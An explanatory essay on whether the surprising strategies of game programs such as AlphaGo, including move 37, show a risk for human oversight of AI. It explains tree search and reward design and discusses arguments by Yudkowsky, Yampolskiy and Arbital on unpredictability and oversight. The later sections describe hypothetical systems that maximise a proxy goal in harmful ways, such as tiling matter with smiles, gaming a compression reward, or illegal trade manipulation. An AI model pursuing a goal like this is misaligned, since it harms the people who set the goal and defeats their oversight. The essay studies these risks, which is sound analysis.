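# Do the unexpected strategies of superhuman game programs show a risk for human oversight of AI?

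## How do game programs come to play moves that experts do not expect?

Google DeepMind developed AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Two later DeepMind programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without any human games, and AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). All three are superhuman, which means they are stronger than the best people in ordinary play but not necessarily perfect. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on the methods behind such programs, that commentators on the match with Lee found AlphaGo's style refreshing and a few of its moves highly surprising. The most famous of these is move 37 of the second game.

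These moves have since become an example in an argument about oversight, meaning people's ability to judge what an AI system does or proposes, and to stop or correct it in time. Some writers argue that if experts cannot follow a program that outplays them at a board game, people may be unable to supervise systems that outdo them at work with real consequences. Others answer that a strange Go move is harmless because it stays inside a game with fixed rules and an exact score. Weighing either argument requires knowing where the moves come from, and they have more than one source.

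### The two games

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, since the opponent cannot fill both at once. Empty points surrounded by only one colour are that colour's territory. The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules that AlphaGo used, each side counts its stones plus its territory, and White adds 7.5 points (the komi) to compensate for moving second, with the half point preventing ties.

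Chess is played on a smaller board than Go, and the aim is checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Many chess games end in a draw. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. This doesn't work in Go, because a stone's value depends on what happens around it, sometimes dozens of moves later.

Chess and Go have too many possible games for a program to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves. That makes roughly 35^80, or 10^123, lines of play in chess and 250^150, or 10^360, in Go. A program therefore has to consider only a few moves in each position, stop searching well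 before the end of the game, and estimate who is winning.

### The policy network and the value network

AlphaGo makes these two cuts with neural networks, which are functions with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible move in a board position before any search. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position.

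DeepMind's team first trained the policy network to imitate human players. They took about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet Go server and adjusted the network to give a higher probability to the move the human player had chosen. On positions held back for testing, the network's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Even the best predictor at the time missed more than four in ten of the moves that strong players chose, so a move that nobody predicted is not unusual in itself.

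The next stage was self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. A second policy network started with the imitator's weights and played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn to beat only its latest opponent. The reward, the number that the system is trained to maximise, was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every point before the end. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's moves less probable. The second network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator.

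That stronger network then played about 30 million more games, mostly to produce examples for the value network. The team took only one position from each game because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone but share the same final result. When the researchers trained the value network on whole human games instead, it memorised outcomes and did badly on new positions.

AlphaGo's value network estimates the result of a game continued from a given position with AlphaGo's own policy network playing both sides. That result only approximates the position's true result under perfect play, which nobody can compute. When AlphaGo prefers a strange move, its preference is therefore based on an estimate.

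### How the search finds an unlikely move

AlphaGo is much stronger than its neural networks alone, mainly because it also uses tree search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. In an internal tournament at five seconds per move, the policy network without any search reached a rating of 1,517, and the full single-machine program reached 2,890. On this scale, a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning.

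Older chess programs tried every move to a certain depth because, as Plaat explains, a move that seems harmless may set up a deep attack. In 2006 Rémi Coulom published a different method for Go, which builds a tree of possible moves one simulated line at a time and judges positions by averaging the results of random continuations. AlphaGo builds on this method, called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree to a position the program has not yet explored further. There the policy network supplies probabilities for the next moves, and the program evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. It then updates the average for every move along the line and adds one to each move's visit count. Visits count the positions examined in the search for one move,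 and more visits mean stronger play. A version of AlphaGo running on many machines won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

At each branching point, the simulation takes the move with the highest score on this rule:

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move, and P is the move's probability according to the policy network. The constant c sets how much the program explores; AlphaGo used 5 in its match against Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely visited. It shrinks as the search visits the move and grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

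A made-up example shows how the search can come to try a move with a very low P. Suppose values run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), although AlphaGo's own scale runs from −1 to +1, and the search has made 40,000 visits, whose square root is 200. Move A, the natural move, has a P of 0.4, nearly all the visits and an average value of 0.50. Its bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 200 / 40,001, about 0.01, so it scores about 0.51. Move B has a P of 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. It has no visits and therefore no average value, so assume a Q of 0.45. Its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 200 / 1, which is 0.10, so it scores 0.55 and gets the next simulation.

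If the program then evaluates the position after B at 0.55, B's bonus halves but its score rises to 0.60. Further visits shrink the bonus to almost nothing, but 0.55 is still higher than A's 0.51, so the search shifts to B and stays there as long as that value holds. If the program had instead evaluated the position at 0.40, B's score would have fallen to 0.45 and the search would have returned to A, as presumably happens with most of the unlikely moves.

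A long search reaches moves that a short one passes over. At 10,000 visits, the same calculation gives A 0.52 and B 0.50, so the program never tries B. With these numbers, B's score overtakes A's at about 17,000 visits, so a real search would have tried B before the 40,000 visits in the example.

When its search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average evaluation, because a few extreme evaluations can distort an average. It would therefore play B only if B overtook A's 40,000 visits. To account for this, the match version of the program searched for longer whenever the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed.

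AlphaGo's search took P from the network trained to imitate people, not from the stronger network produced by self-play. Silver and colleagues found that the program played better this way. They presume this is because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. A tiny P in AlphaGo is therefore close to a prediction that a strong amateur would not play the move, but the search can still choose it.

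### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, no longer trained on human games. It started from random weights and learned by self-play alone, and after three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extended the method to other games and was given the rules of each game and almost nothing else.

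AlphaZero has one network with two outputs, so that the same weights serve as policy network and value network: the move probabilities **p** and the expected result v. In training it plays both sides, with 800 simulations per move, and picks moves in proportion to their visits. When the game ends with a result z (+1, 0 or −1), training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

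The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match **π**, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The last term keeps the weights θ small (its c is unrelated to the c in the search rule).

The middle term lets discoveries build on each other. Suppose a search gives move B 60% of the visits, though the network had given it a probability of one in ten thousand. Training then moves B's probability in such positions towards 0.6. The next search starts from there and uses its visits to explore the positions that follow B. The program also adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that unlikely moves are sometimes tried. AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours of Go training, and 44 million in nine hours of chess training. It then lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish,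 the leading chess program of the time.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in smaller ways. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new one won 55% of the games between them, whereas AlphaZero continually updated a single network. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or mirroring a Go position does not change its value, which is not true of chess.

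A program that has never seen a human game can still rediscover much of what people have learned about chess. Silver and colleagues looked at the twelve most popular human chess openings and found that AlphaZero had discovered each one independently and played it frequently during training. The surprising moves are departures from a large body of play that the program shares with people.

### Where the surprise comes from

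Game programs find moves that experts do not expect partly because they have more experience and search more positions than a person can. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 5,700 years to play the 21 million games of Go that AlphaZero played. Speed of calculation explains less than one might expect, since AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero was better at judging which positions deserved attention and what they were worth. Someone checking a strange move can replay the line of play that supports it, but the move also rests on a number from the value network, which comes without reasons.

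Experts sometimes agree with the program afterwards. In an informal game in 2015, Fan Hui did not play the reply that AlphaGo's search had predicted, but he preferred that reply in his later commentary. An unexpected move can also be a mistake. Silver and colleagues note that a deep network may introduce spurious evaluation errors, which tend to cancel out when the search averages over many positions. The weaknesses of KataGo, a later open-source Go program, show that these errors do not always cancel out.

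The reward used in training also leads to moves that experts do not expect. AlphaGo's training gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Given a choice between a 90% chance of a narrow win and an 89% chance of a large one, the program takes the narrow win, because its expected reward is 0.80 rather than 0.78. Human players sensibly tend to keep a large lead, because they cannot tell 90% from 89% and the extra points protect them from their own later mistakes. To them, the program seems to give points away when it is ahead. Because training ignored the margin, AlphaGo's value network applied only to games with a komi of 7.5, and DeepMind's team had to keep that komi in handicap games, against the usual custom.

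The same logic applies in chess, but it has to account for draws, so AlphaZero maximises the expected result rather than the probability of winning. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide to the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, gives the simplest formula as Q = W − L, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A position with a 30% chance of winning and no risk of losing therefore has the same value, 0.30, as one with a 65% chance of winning and a 35% chance of losing. Few people would consider the two equally good before the last round of a tournament. A spectator who learns what the program maximises will find such choices much less odd, even without becoming a better player.

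In games with hidden information, deliberate randomness is a third source of unexpected moves. Suppose a poker player bets 100 into a pot of 100, so the opponent must pay 100 for a chance to win 200. If exactly one such bet in three is a bluff, calling wins 200 a third of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time. That averages zero, so the opponent gains nothing by always calling or always folding. The opponent could exploit any other rate of bluffing, or any visible pattern in when the player bluffs, so the player has to leave each decision to chance.

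Fog-of-war chess, in which each side sees only the squares its own pieces can move to, works in a similar way. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the game's top-ranked human player 16 games to 4. Obscuro keeps a list of all the positions consistent with what it has seen, often hundreds of thousands, and draws a few hundred at random. It builds a game tree from these and computes an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The resulting strategy may include bluffing or choosing randomly between several moves with set probabilities.

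Obscuro chooses among its three most probable moves at most, and it randomises only when its calculations suggest that doing so is safe. Over 1,000 games, this version scored 70.2% against one without the restrictions. Ordinary chess and Go do not call for bluffing, since both players see everything. AlphaZero randomises in training, but in match play it takes the move its search visited most often, so its strangest moves there cannot be attributed to random choice.

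### Four tasks of oversight

Whether this makes a program hard to oversee depends on what the overseer has to do. Oversight involves at least predicting the program's actions, predicting their results, judging proposed actions, and intervening.

Predicting an action means naming the move before the program plays it. Programs make this harder by searching more widely, ignoring the margin of victory and randomising. But human players often fail to predict each other's exact moves too, as the 57% figure for strong amateurs suggests, and arbiters can still supervise their tournaments.

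Predicting who will win is far easier than predicting the moves. Single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, so someone who could not have guessed any of its moves could still have picked the winner in all but one game by always choosing AlphaGo.

A person deciding whether a proposed move is good can take their time, replay the main line and consult another program. They also need the right standard. Someone who judges moves by the points they gain will reject sound moves from a program that maximises its chance of winning. In fog-of-war chess, a person cannot tell from a single bluff whether the program bluffs at the right rate, and needs its strategy or a long record of its games to judge that.

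Intervening means stopping or correcting the program before the action takes effect. A person can halt a game without predicting the next move, but needs enough time to do so. AlphaZero spent a minute on each move in its matches, which is long enough for a veto, but only about 40 milliseconds on each move of its chess training, which is too short. A person who blocks a move must also choose another, and if the program is the stronger player and its move was sound, the replacement will often be worse.

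## How strange was AlphaGo's move 37?

A human official with a veto over AlphaGo's moves in Seoul would probably have used it on move 37 of the second game. The broadcast commentators thought the move was a mistake. Two days later, the news site Quartz wrote that AlphaGo's intuition was "not of the human kind" and linked the move to a classic fear about AI, that machines will find unforeseen and catastrophic ways to reach the goals people set them. Go players can now use programs much stronger than AlphaGo to check how unusual the move was and how much it contributed to AlphaGo's win.

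### The position

AlphaGo played Black in the game on 10 March 2016, so it moved first. At move 36, Lee placed a white stone on the right side at Q11, on the fourth line from the edge. (Letters mark the columns from the left, skipping I, and numbers mark the rows from the bottom.) AlphaGo played move 37 at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line nearer the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge and builds strength facing the middle of the board.

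Shoulder hits are common, but players normally use them from the fourth line against a stone on the third. The defender gets territory along the edge, the attacker gets a wall facing the centre, and players regard the trade as roughly fair. A shoulder hit on the fifth line looked wrong because it seemed to concede much more territory. Suppose White had a wall along the third line on all four sides and Black had one just inside it on the fourth. White would hold 192 of the 361 intersections and Black 169. If both walls moved in by one line, White would hold 240 and Black only 121. No real game looks like this, and AlphaGo was pressing on only one side.

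*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, describes a first impression of move 37 as a beginner's move, because White could answer at Q10 and firm up the whole right side. A Google Arts & Culture exhibit includes the verdict that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". The timing also looked odd. According to a Wired report that the blogger rfmcdonald quoted, AlphaGo was essentially abandoning a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere.

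Lee pushed up at P11 to protect the area above, rather than playing Q10. AlphaGo extended to O10, Lee jumped to N12, and AlphaGo turned to the lower left. At move 63, AlphaGo played Q10 itself. By the endgame it had pushed Lee's border on that side back two lines, so Lee never got all the territory that move 37 had seemed to give him.

### What the experts said

Michael Redmond, a top-ranked (9 dan) American professional, was commentating in English and copying the moves onto a demonstration board. He placed the stone at P10 and then moved it somewhere else, apparently assuming someone had relayed the move wrongly. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. Redmond later called the move creative and unique. Fan Hui, who had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October, also found it odd at first. He then said he had never seen a human play it, and kept repeating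 the word "beautiful".

Lee left the room, came back to think, and spent about 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply. Each player had started with two hours, plus three one-minute overtime periods. At the press conference that evening, Lee said of the whole game that he was "quite speechless" and had never felt he was leading, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). He later said of the move itself that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him that it was creative, according to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's page about the program.

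Other professionals reacted more calmly. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, described move 37 as "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and called Lee's reply exquisite. He used the word "brilliant" only for three much later AlphaGo moves (151, 157 and 159).

Some of the experts who changed their minds about the move during the game may have been influenced more by AlphaGo's record than by anything they saw on the board. They knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan 5–0 and had won the first game against Lee the day before. They had not worked out that the move was good, and any benefit from it would have come dozens of moves later.

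### What "one in ten thousand" measured

Just after the match, Google reported that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Some later accounts put the chance at one in ten million, but Google DeepMind's page also gives 1 in 10,000, so that figure is the more reliable one.

The number comes from AlphaGo's policy network, so it estimates how often strong amateurs would choose P10 in that position. It does not measure how good the move is or how likely AlphaGo was to play it. It is also an imperfect estimate for Lee's peers, since a top professional may consider moves that strong amateurs never would.

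The figure also sounds more extraordinary than it is, because a Go position offers so many moves. Suppose a typical position contains 50 moves that a person would each play with a probability of one in ten thousand. The chance that the person plays one of those 50 is then one in 200. The second game lasted 211 moves, so on these invented but not unreasonable numbers, such a move would occur about once a game. Most such moves are presumably blunders. Move 37 was unusual because it was both improbable and good, and three days later Lee also played a good move to which Google gave identical odds.

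Bailey notes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the search behind the move, P10, had random elements. It is therefore unclear whether the same program would have played it on a second run.

The main developer of KataGo, a program many players now use to analyse games, reports that a recent version of its policy network gives P10 a probability of about 25% before any search, 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. But the two networks estimate different things. AlphaGo's predicted what people would play, while KataGo's learned from self-play and predicts what KataGo's own search will choose. The two figures together suggest that the move was rare among people and fairly ordinary for a strong program.

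There is also reason to doubt that only enormous calculation could have found move 37. KataGo's developer, an expert amateur himself, points out that there are no critical tactics around P10 to solve. The plausible continuations, and the shapes they leave on the board, are obvious. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later, and he doubts that any person or program could judge that by calculation alone. Professionals in 2016 could see what the move would lead to, but they did not expect the result to be good for Black.

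### Did the move win the game?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the usual account on the match's tenth anniversary. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he wrote that move 37 "proved to be decisive" because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was just where AlphaGo needed it. Google DeepMind's page also calls the move pivotal.

Later analysis confirms that the move was good but attributes much less of the result to it. In the analysis site AI Sensei's KataGo review of the game, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's top choice was to make one exchange elsewhere (a move and its answer) and then play the same shoulder hit. KataGo's developer reports that stronger programs' evaluations hardly change over move 37 and the next two or three moves. He adds that Lee's reply was fine and that both players had other options that were about equally good.

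The flat evaluation would not prove much by itself. A strong program's estimate is already based on the player finding a good move, so even a brilliant move leaves it about the same and only mistakes change it much. A move's importance depends on how much better it is than the best alternative. If move 37 kept Black's winning chances at 50% and the next-best move cut them to 20%, move 37 would be decisive. If the next-best move kept them at 49%, AlphaGo could have played that instead and lost almost nothing. The developer's remark that other moves were about as good puts move 37 much nearer the second case. This remark, more than the flat evaluation, undermines the claim that move 37 won the game.

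Hassabis may still be right that the stone proved useful a hundred moves later, but that would not show that AlphaGo had foreseen those moves or would have lost without the stone.

Human accounts of the game also place the turning point later. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, and concludes that the move did not win the game. An Younggil thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame. The British Go Association attributed the loss to middle-game play in the centre. Lee, however, felt that he never led. The American Go E-Journal also reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo's estimate was in its own favour from the midway point, when the commentators could not tell who was ahead.

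Professionals' inability to tell who is winning halfway through a game matters more for oversight than move 37 does, because it leaves them with no reliable way to judge any of the moves around that point, including the ones that look normal. An observer can set aside a single surprising move and come back to it.

Move 37 may have hurt Lee in a different way, by surprising him. He used about a sixth of his remaining time on it, and by the end of the game he was in his last overtime period while AlphaGo was still in its first. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* calls the move a blow "in human terms". Nobody has measured the effect, and a surprise can take up an opponent's time and shake their composure whether or not the move is good.

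### Game 4

By the fourth game, on 13 March, commentators had learned to distrust their own criticism of AlphaGo's moves. Late in game 2 they had called its move 167 a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a real chance, but AlphaGo won the game. An Younggil suggested that such slack-looking moves might be better understood as a "declaration of victory", since the program maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin.

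Lee had lost three games and was playing White. He took territory in the corners and along the edges, let AlphaGo build up strength at the top and in the centre, and then invaded. He was apparently trying to force one all-or-nothing fight, because AlphaGo kept winning games made up of many small advantages. AlphaGo's move 47 was another shoulder hit, but a conventional one, on the fourth line. By move 76, commentators were beginning to think Lee's position was hopeless.

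At move 78 Lee wedged a stone between two black stones in the centre, at L11. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called it a divine move and said he had not seen it coming. Google acknowledged in its match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, that AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, but the program still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. Commentators thought its moves from 83 to 85 were reasonable. AlphaGo's estimate fell sharply only at move 87, and from then until move 101 it played a series of very bad moves. Lee had taken the lead by move 92. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, when its estimated chance of winning had fallen below 20%.

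Spectators could not easily see that the program had gone wrong. Commentators wondered whether AlphaGo's unexpected moves were errors or unusual strategies that would bring it another win, according to the IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016). *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google’s DeepMind AI* (2016) reports the same uncertainty and quotes Hassabis's message during the game that AlphaGo had "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87". Afterwards, Redmond said that move 78 was brilliant and had enabled Lee to win, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

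David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected that the failure came from a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. To save computation, the search neglects lines of play that look unpromising, and sometimes a neglected line turns out to be the important one. He wrote this before anyone had published an analysis of the failure, but it fits the way AlphaGo's search works. The policy network also supplies probabilities for the opponent's moves, and a reply with a probability of one in ten thousand gets few simulations unless early results favour it. Moves 37 and 78 had about the same probability. AlphaGo's search explored move 37 enough to choose it but, if Ormerod is right, explored move 78 too little to prepare for it.

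The contrast also matches what KataGo's developer says about today's programs. They are far better than people at judging quiet positions with many reasonable moves, like the one in which AlphaGo played move 37. They are weaker in long, sharp sequences that depend on one exact reply, where professionals can still occasionally out-calculate them.

AlphaGo won the fifth game, although Hassabis said that it had made a "bad mistake" early on. Redmond guessed that it had missed a capturing pattern that human players learn to recognise. Over the week, neither the look of a move nor the result of the game was a reliable guide to the move's quality. AlphaGo played a good move that looked bad, lost a game with moves that were as bad as they looked, and won another game despite a serious error.

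### Unusual styles in other games

AlphaZero became known among chess players for its sacrifices. It would give up pawns, or even a piece, with no immediate prospect of winning them back, to make its remaining pieces more active and leave its opponent's less room to move. Human masters had long known about such sacrifices, but AlphaZero made them more readily and for longer-term benefits. Hassabis regards its strategies as new, even though players had already analysed chess heavily with other programs.

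Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It sometimes bet several times the size of the pot, while professionals rarely bet much more than the pot. A player who bets the size of the pot can bluff one time in three before the opponent gains by always calling. If the player bets 300 into a pot of 100, the opponent must pay 300 for a chance to win 400, and the share of bluffs can rise to three in seven. A large bet therefore lets a player bluff more often, if the rest of the player's strategy supports it.

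In the team game Dota 2, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, characters who normally leave those resources to their teammates. Any player can understand that idea immediately, even if they doubt that it works. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player of the strategy game StarCraft II, called the play of DeepMind's program AlphaStar "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how many of the game's possibilities professionals had explored. He described how the play felt to an expert, but he did not identify a strategy that experts could not understand.

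Most of these choices can be described in one sentence, as can move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. They surprised people because players had agreed, usually for decent reasons, that such choices were not worth making.

### How far "alien" fits

"Alien" is a poor description of move 37. The move is a standard shape played one line higher than usual. KataGo's developer does not think it categorically different from surprising moves by human professionals, who also find moves that most strong amateurs would not consider. Lee had never seen anything like it in that position, and he needed about 15 minutes to find a reply that is good according to later analysis. His reply shows that a top player could still play sensibly after the move, but it does not prove that Lee understood why AlphaGo had chosen it, since answering a move well is easier than judging whether it was the right choice.

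The gap in strength between people and programs is also smaller than the word "superhuman" suggests. Shin Jinseo, the top human player, later played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which is roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two, according to Lantz in *go lives*. Three games are a small sample, but the handicap was enough to make him competitive in them.

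The word "alien" reflects what experts knew in March 2016 more than it describes the move. They had a rule of thumb about the fifth line that had served them well, and no experience of programs that judged positions better than they did. A year later, *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) described players of all levels trying new moves and re-evaluating centuries of inherited knowledge.

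Experts later relied largely on KataGo, a stronger program that also learned by self-play, to conclude that move 37 was good and that other moves were about as good. Someone overseeing AlphaGo during the match had no such program to consult. They had AlphaGo's own estimate of its chances of winning. Three days after move 37, that estimate was still 70% just after Lee played the move that beat AlphaGo.

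## Why would a strategy that people cannot predict be harder to supervise?

While AlphaGo was winning its third game against Lee, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, posted an essay about the match. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he used the games to illustrate the trouble people would have with any system more capable than themselves. He set out many of the same ideas on Arbital, a reference website, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, later offered a proof of one of them. Neither man lays out the whole argument in one place, but their texts together give roughly this:

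1. Anyone who could predict every move of a program could play as well as the program does.
2. People therefore cannot predict exactly what a system more capable than themselves will do.
3. Such a system finds options that people have not thought of, and the option that best serves its goal may be one that people would not have wanted.
4. In a complicated enough setting, people cannot see what some of these options will lead to, even when they know the exact actions.
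5. People can supervise a system only if they can predict its actions or judge them on sight.
6. So people cannot supervise a system more capable than themselves.

Predicting a system's behaviour and managing it are different tasks, and a person may be able to do one without the other. Some writers nevertheless infer that people cannot supervise what they cannot predict. An article in The Conversation, published in the month of the match, called it "farcical" to think that people could predict or manage the worst behaviour of AI systems whose probable behaviour they cannot imagine.

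### Predicting every move

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this unpredictability with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making them. Its programmers were much weaker players, so by building it they gave up the ability to work out its moves in their heads. The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

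In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof by contradiction that no person can predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict them all, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy used the proof again in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

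The proof in *Unpredictability of AI* rules out only perfect prediction, as the journal version's subtitle shows ("On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent"). Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. Suppose a grandmaster has a 95% chance of predicting each move of a chess program. Over 40 moves, the grandmaster will get about 38 right, but the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Someone can therefore predict a program very well and still lose to it because of the two moves they missed.

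The proof also assumes that the person works without help. If a program always gives the same answer in the same position, anyone can learn its next move in advance by running a copy, even though this doesn't make them a better player. A supervisor also knows a system's actions in advance if the system has to submit them for approval. In such cases the supervisor only has to judge the action and doesn't need to predict it.

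Something can be unpredictable without having superior ability. Dice are unpredictable, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program may surprise people by searching possibilities they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Superior ability also does not always make a player unpredictable. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too.

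Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", although he thinks people can still make AI safer. The impossibility doesn't follow from his proof. If a program can only choose legal chess moves, and every legal chess move is harmless, then the program is harmless even if nobody can predict its moves. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. But engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed with that in mind, though this is far harder for a large neural network.

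### Moves and results

Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict the exact actions of an agent more capable than oneself, while still expecting it to reach its goal. Chess ratings show how far apart these two kinds of prediction can be. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

The lead is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a point. With a lead of 800 rating points, the expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99, so the stronger player should score about 99 points in 100 games.

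Suppose a spectator knows nothing about chess except the rules and the players' ratings. If the stronger player has 20 legal moves each turn, the spectator can only give each a 5% chance. The chance of guessing all 40 of that player's moves in a game is one in 20^40, or about one in 10^52. The spectator can still be about 99% confident that the stronger player will win.

Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose someone playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the forecast of the result is very different, because RandomBlue will soon blunder.

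An unlikely move should also change the player's expectations differently in the two games. The player should expect to do worse after one from Deep Blue, which has probably found something better than the expected move, but better after one from RandomBlue. The difference comes from knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, which the probabilities alone do not show.

People can make other broad predictions. *Keep the Future Human* points out that a top chess program may play moves no person could predict, but it will generally do nothing except play chess.

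A supervisor can therefore have good reason to rely on a system whose individual actions they don't understand. In the Elo example, the reason is a long record of games played under the same rules and scored the same way. The supervisor could infer much less from that record if the system were pursuing a different goal.

### What the system is trying to achieve

Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win. Suppose instead that a supervisor is only 70% sure that a system is pursuing the intended goal, and that the system reaches whatever goal it pursues 99% of the time. If it were pursuing some other goal, the intended result would still happen 10% of the time by luck. The chance of the intended result is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 72%.

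Even if a more capable system reached its goal 99.9% of the time, the 72% chance of the intended result would rise by less than one percentage point. It could even fall, because a more capable system with the wrong goal might be less likely to produce the intended result by luck. To do much better than 72%, the supervisor has to become surer of the system's goal.

Knowing what number a system maximises may not be enough to supervise it. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes people who tell an AI system to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. The system finds that it can produce far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into tiny smiling faces. The designers chose the goal because the best way they could think of to achieve it was a good one, and they missed a higher-scoring way that they would have hated.

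Arbital gives a less fanciful example from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He thought that a system would do art and science if its goal were to keep finding better ways to compress what it observes. But the system could score much higher by having a device encrypt a stream of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The stream looks random until the key appears, and then the system can compress all of it. The system could repeat this for ever without learning anything about the world.

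The article in The Conversation applies the same worry to share trading. A program trained to maximise returns would rediscover every known method of making money and find some new ones. Several known methods are illegal price manipulation, and some of the new ones might be just as unethical. The article asks how anyone could stop the program from using a method that no human trader has discovered.

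Yudkowsky also saw an unforeseen maximum in AlphaGo's play. People had expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead in territory, but AlphaGo won its early games against Lee without one. This shows that people can be wrong about how a system will achieve a goal. Unlike the smiles example, the outcome wasn't harmful, because DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and it did. AlphaGo's games are therefore much stronger evidence that capable systems find unexpected methods than that these methods harm the people who set the goal.

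### An air conditioner in the 11th century

A program can surprise people because it examined more possibilities than they had time to consider. Yudkowsky calls this cognitive uncontainability, meaning that the program has options people cannot imagine. They may still understand immediately why a choice is good once they see it.

Strong cognitive uncontainability is his term for strategies whose merit people cannot see even when shown the exact actions. He asks the reader to imagine someone in the 11th century trying to work out how people in the 21st century cool their houses, with enough computing power to search a vast number of proposals but only 11th-century knowledge to judge them by. Running water through the house and letting it evaporate might seem promising, because sweat cools the skin. But the person would reject a diagram of an air conditioner as nonsense because they don't know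 how pressure and heat are related, and more computing power would only produce more diagrams they would reject.

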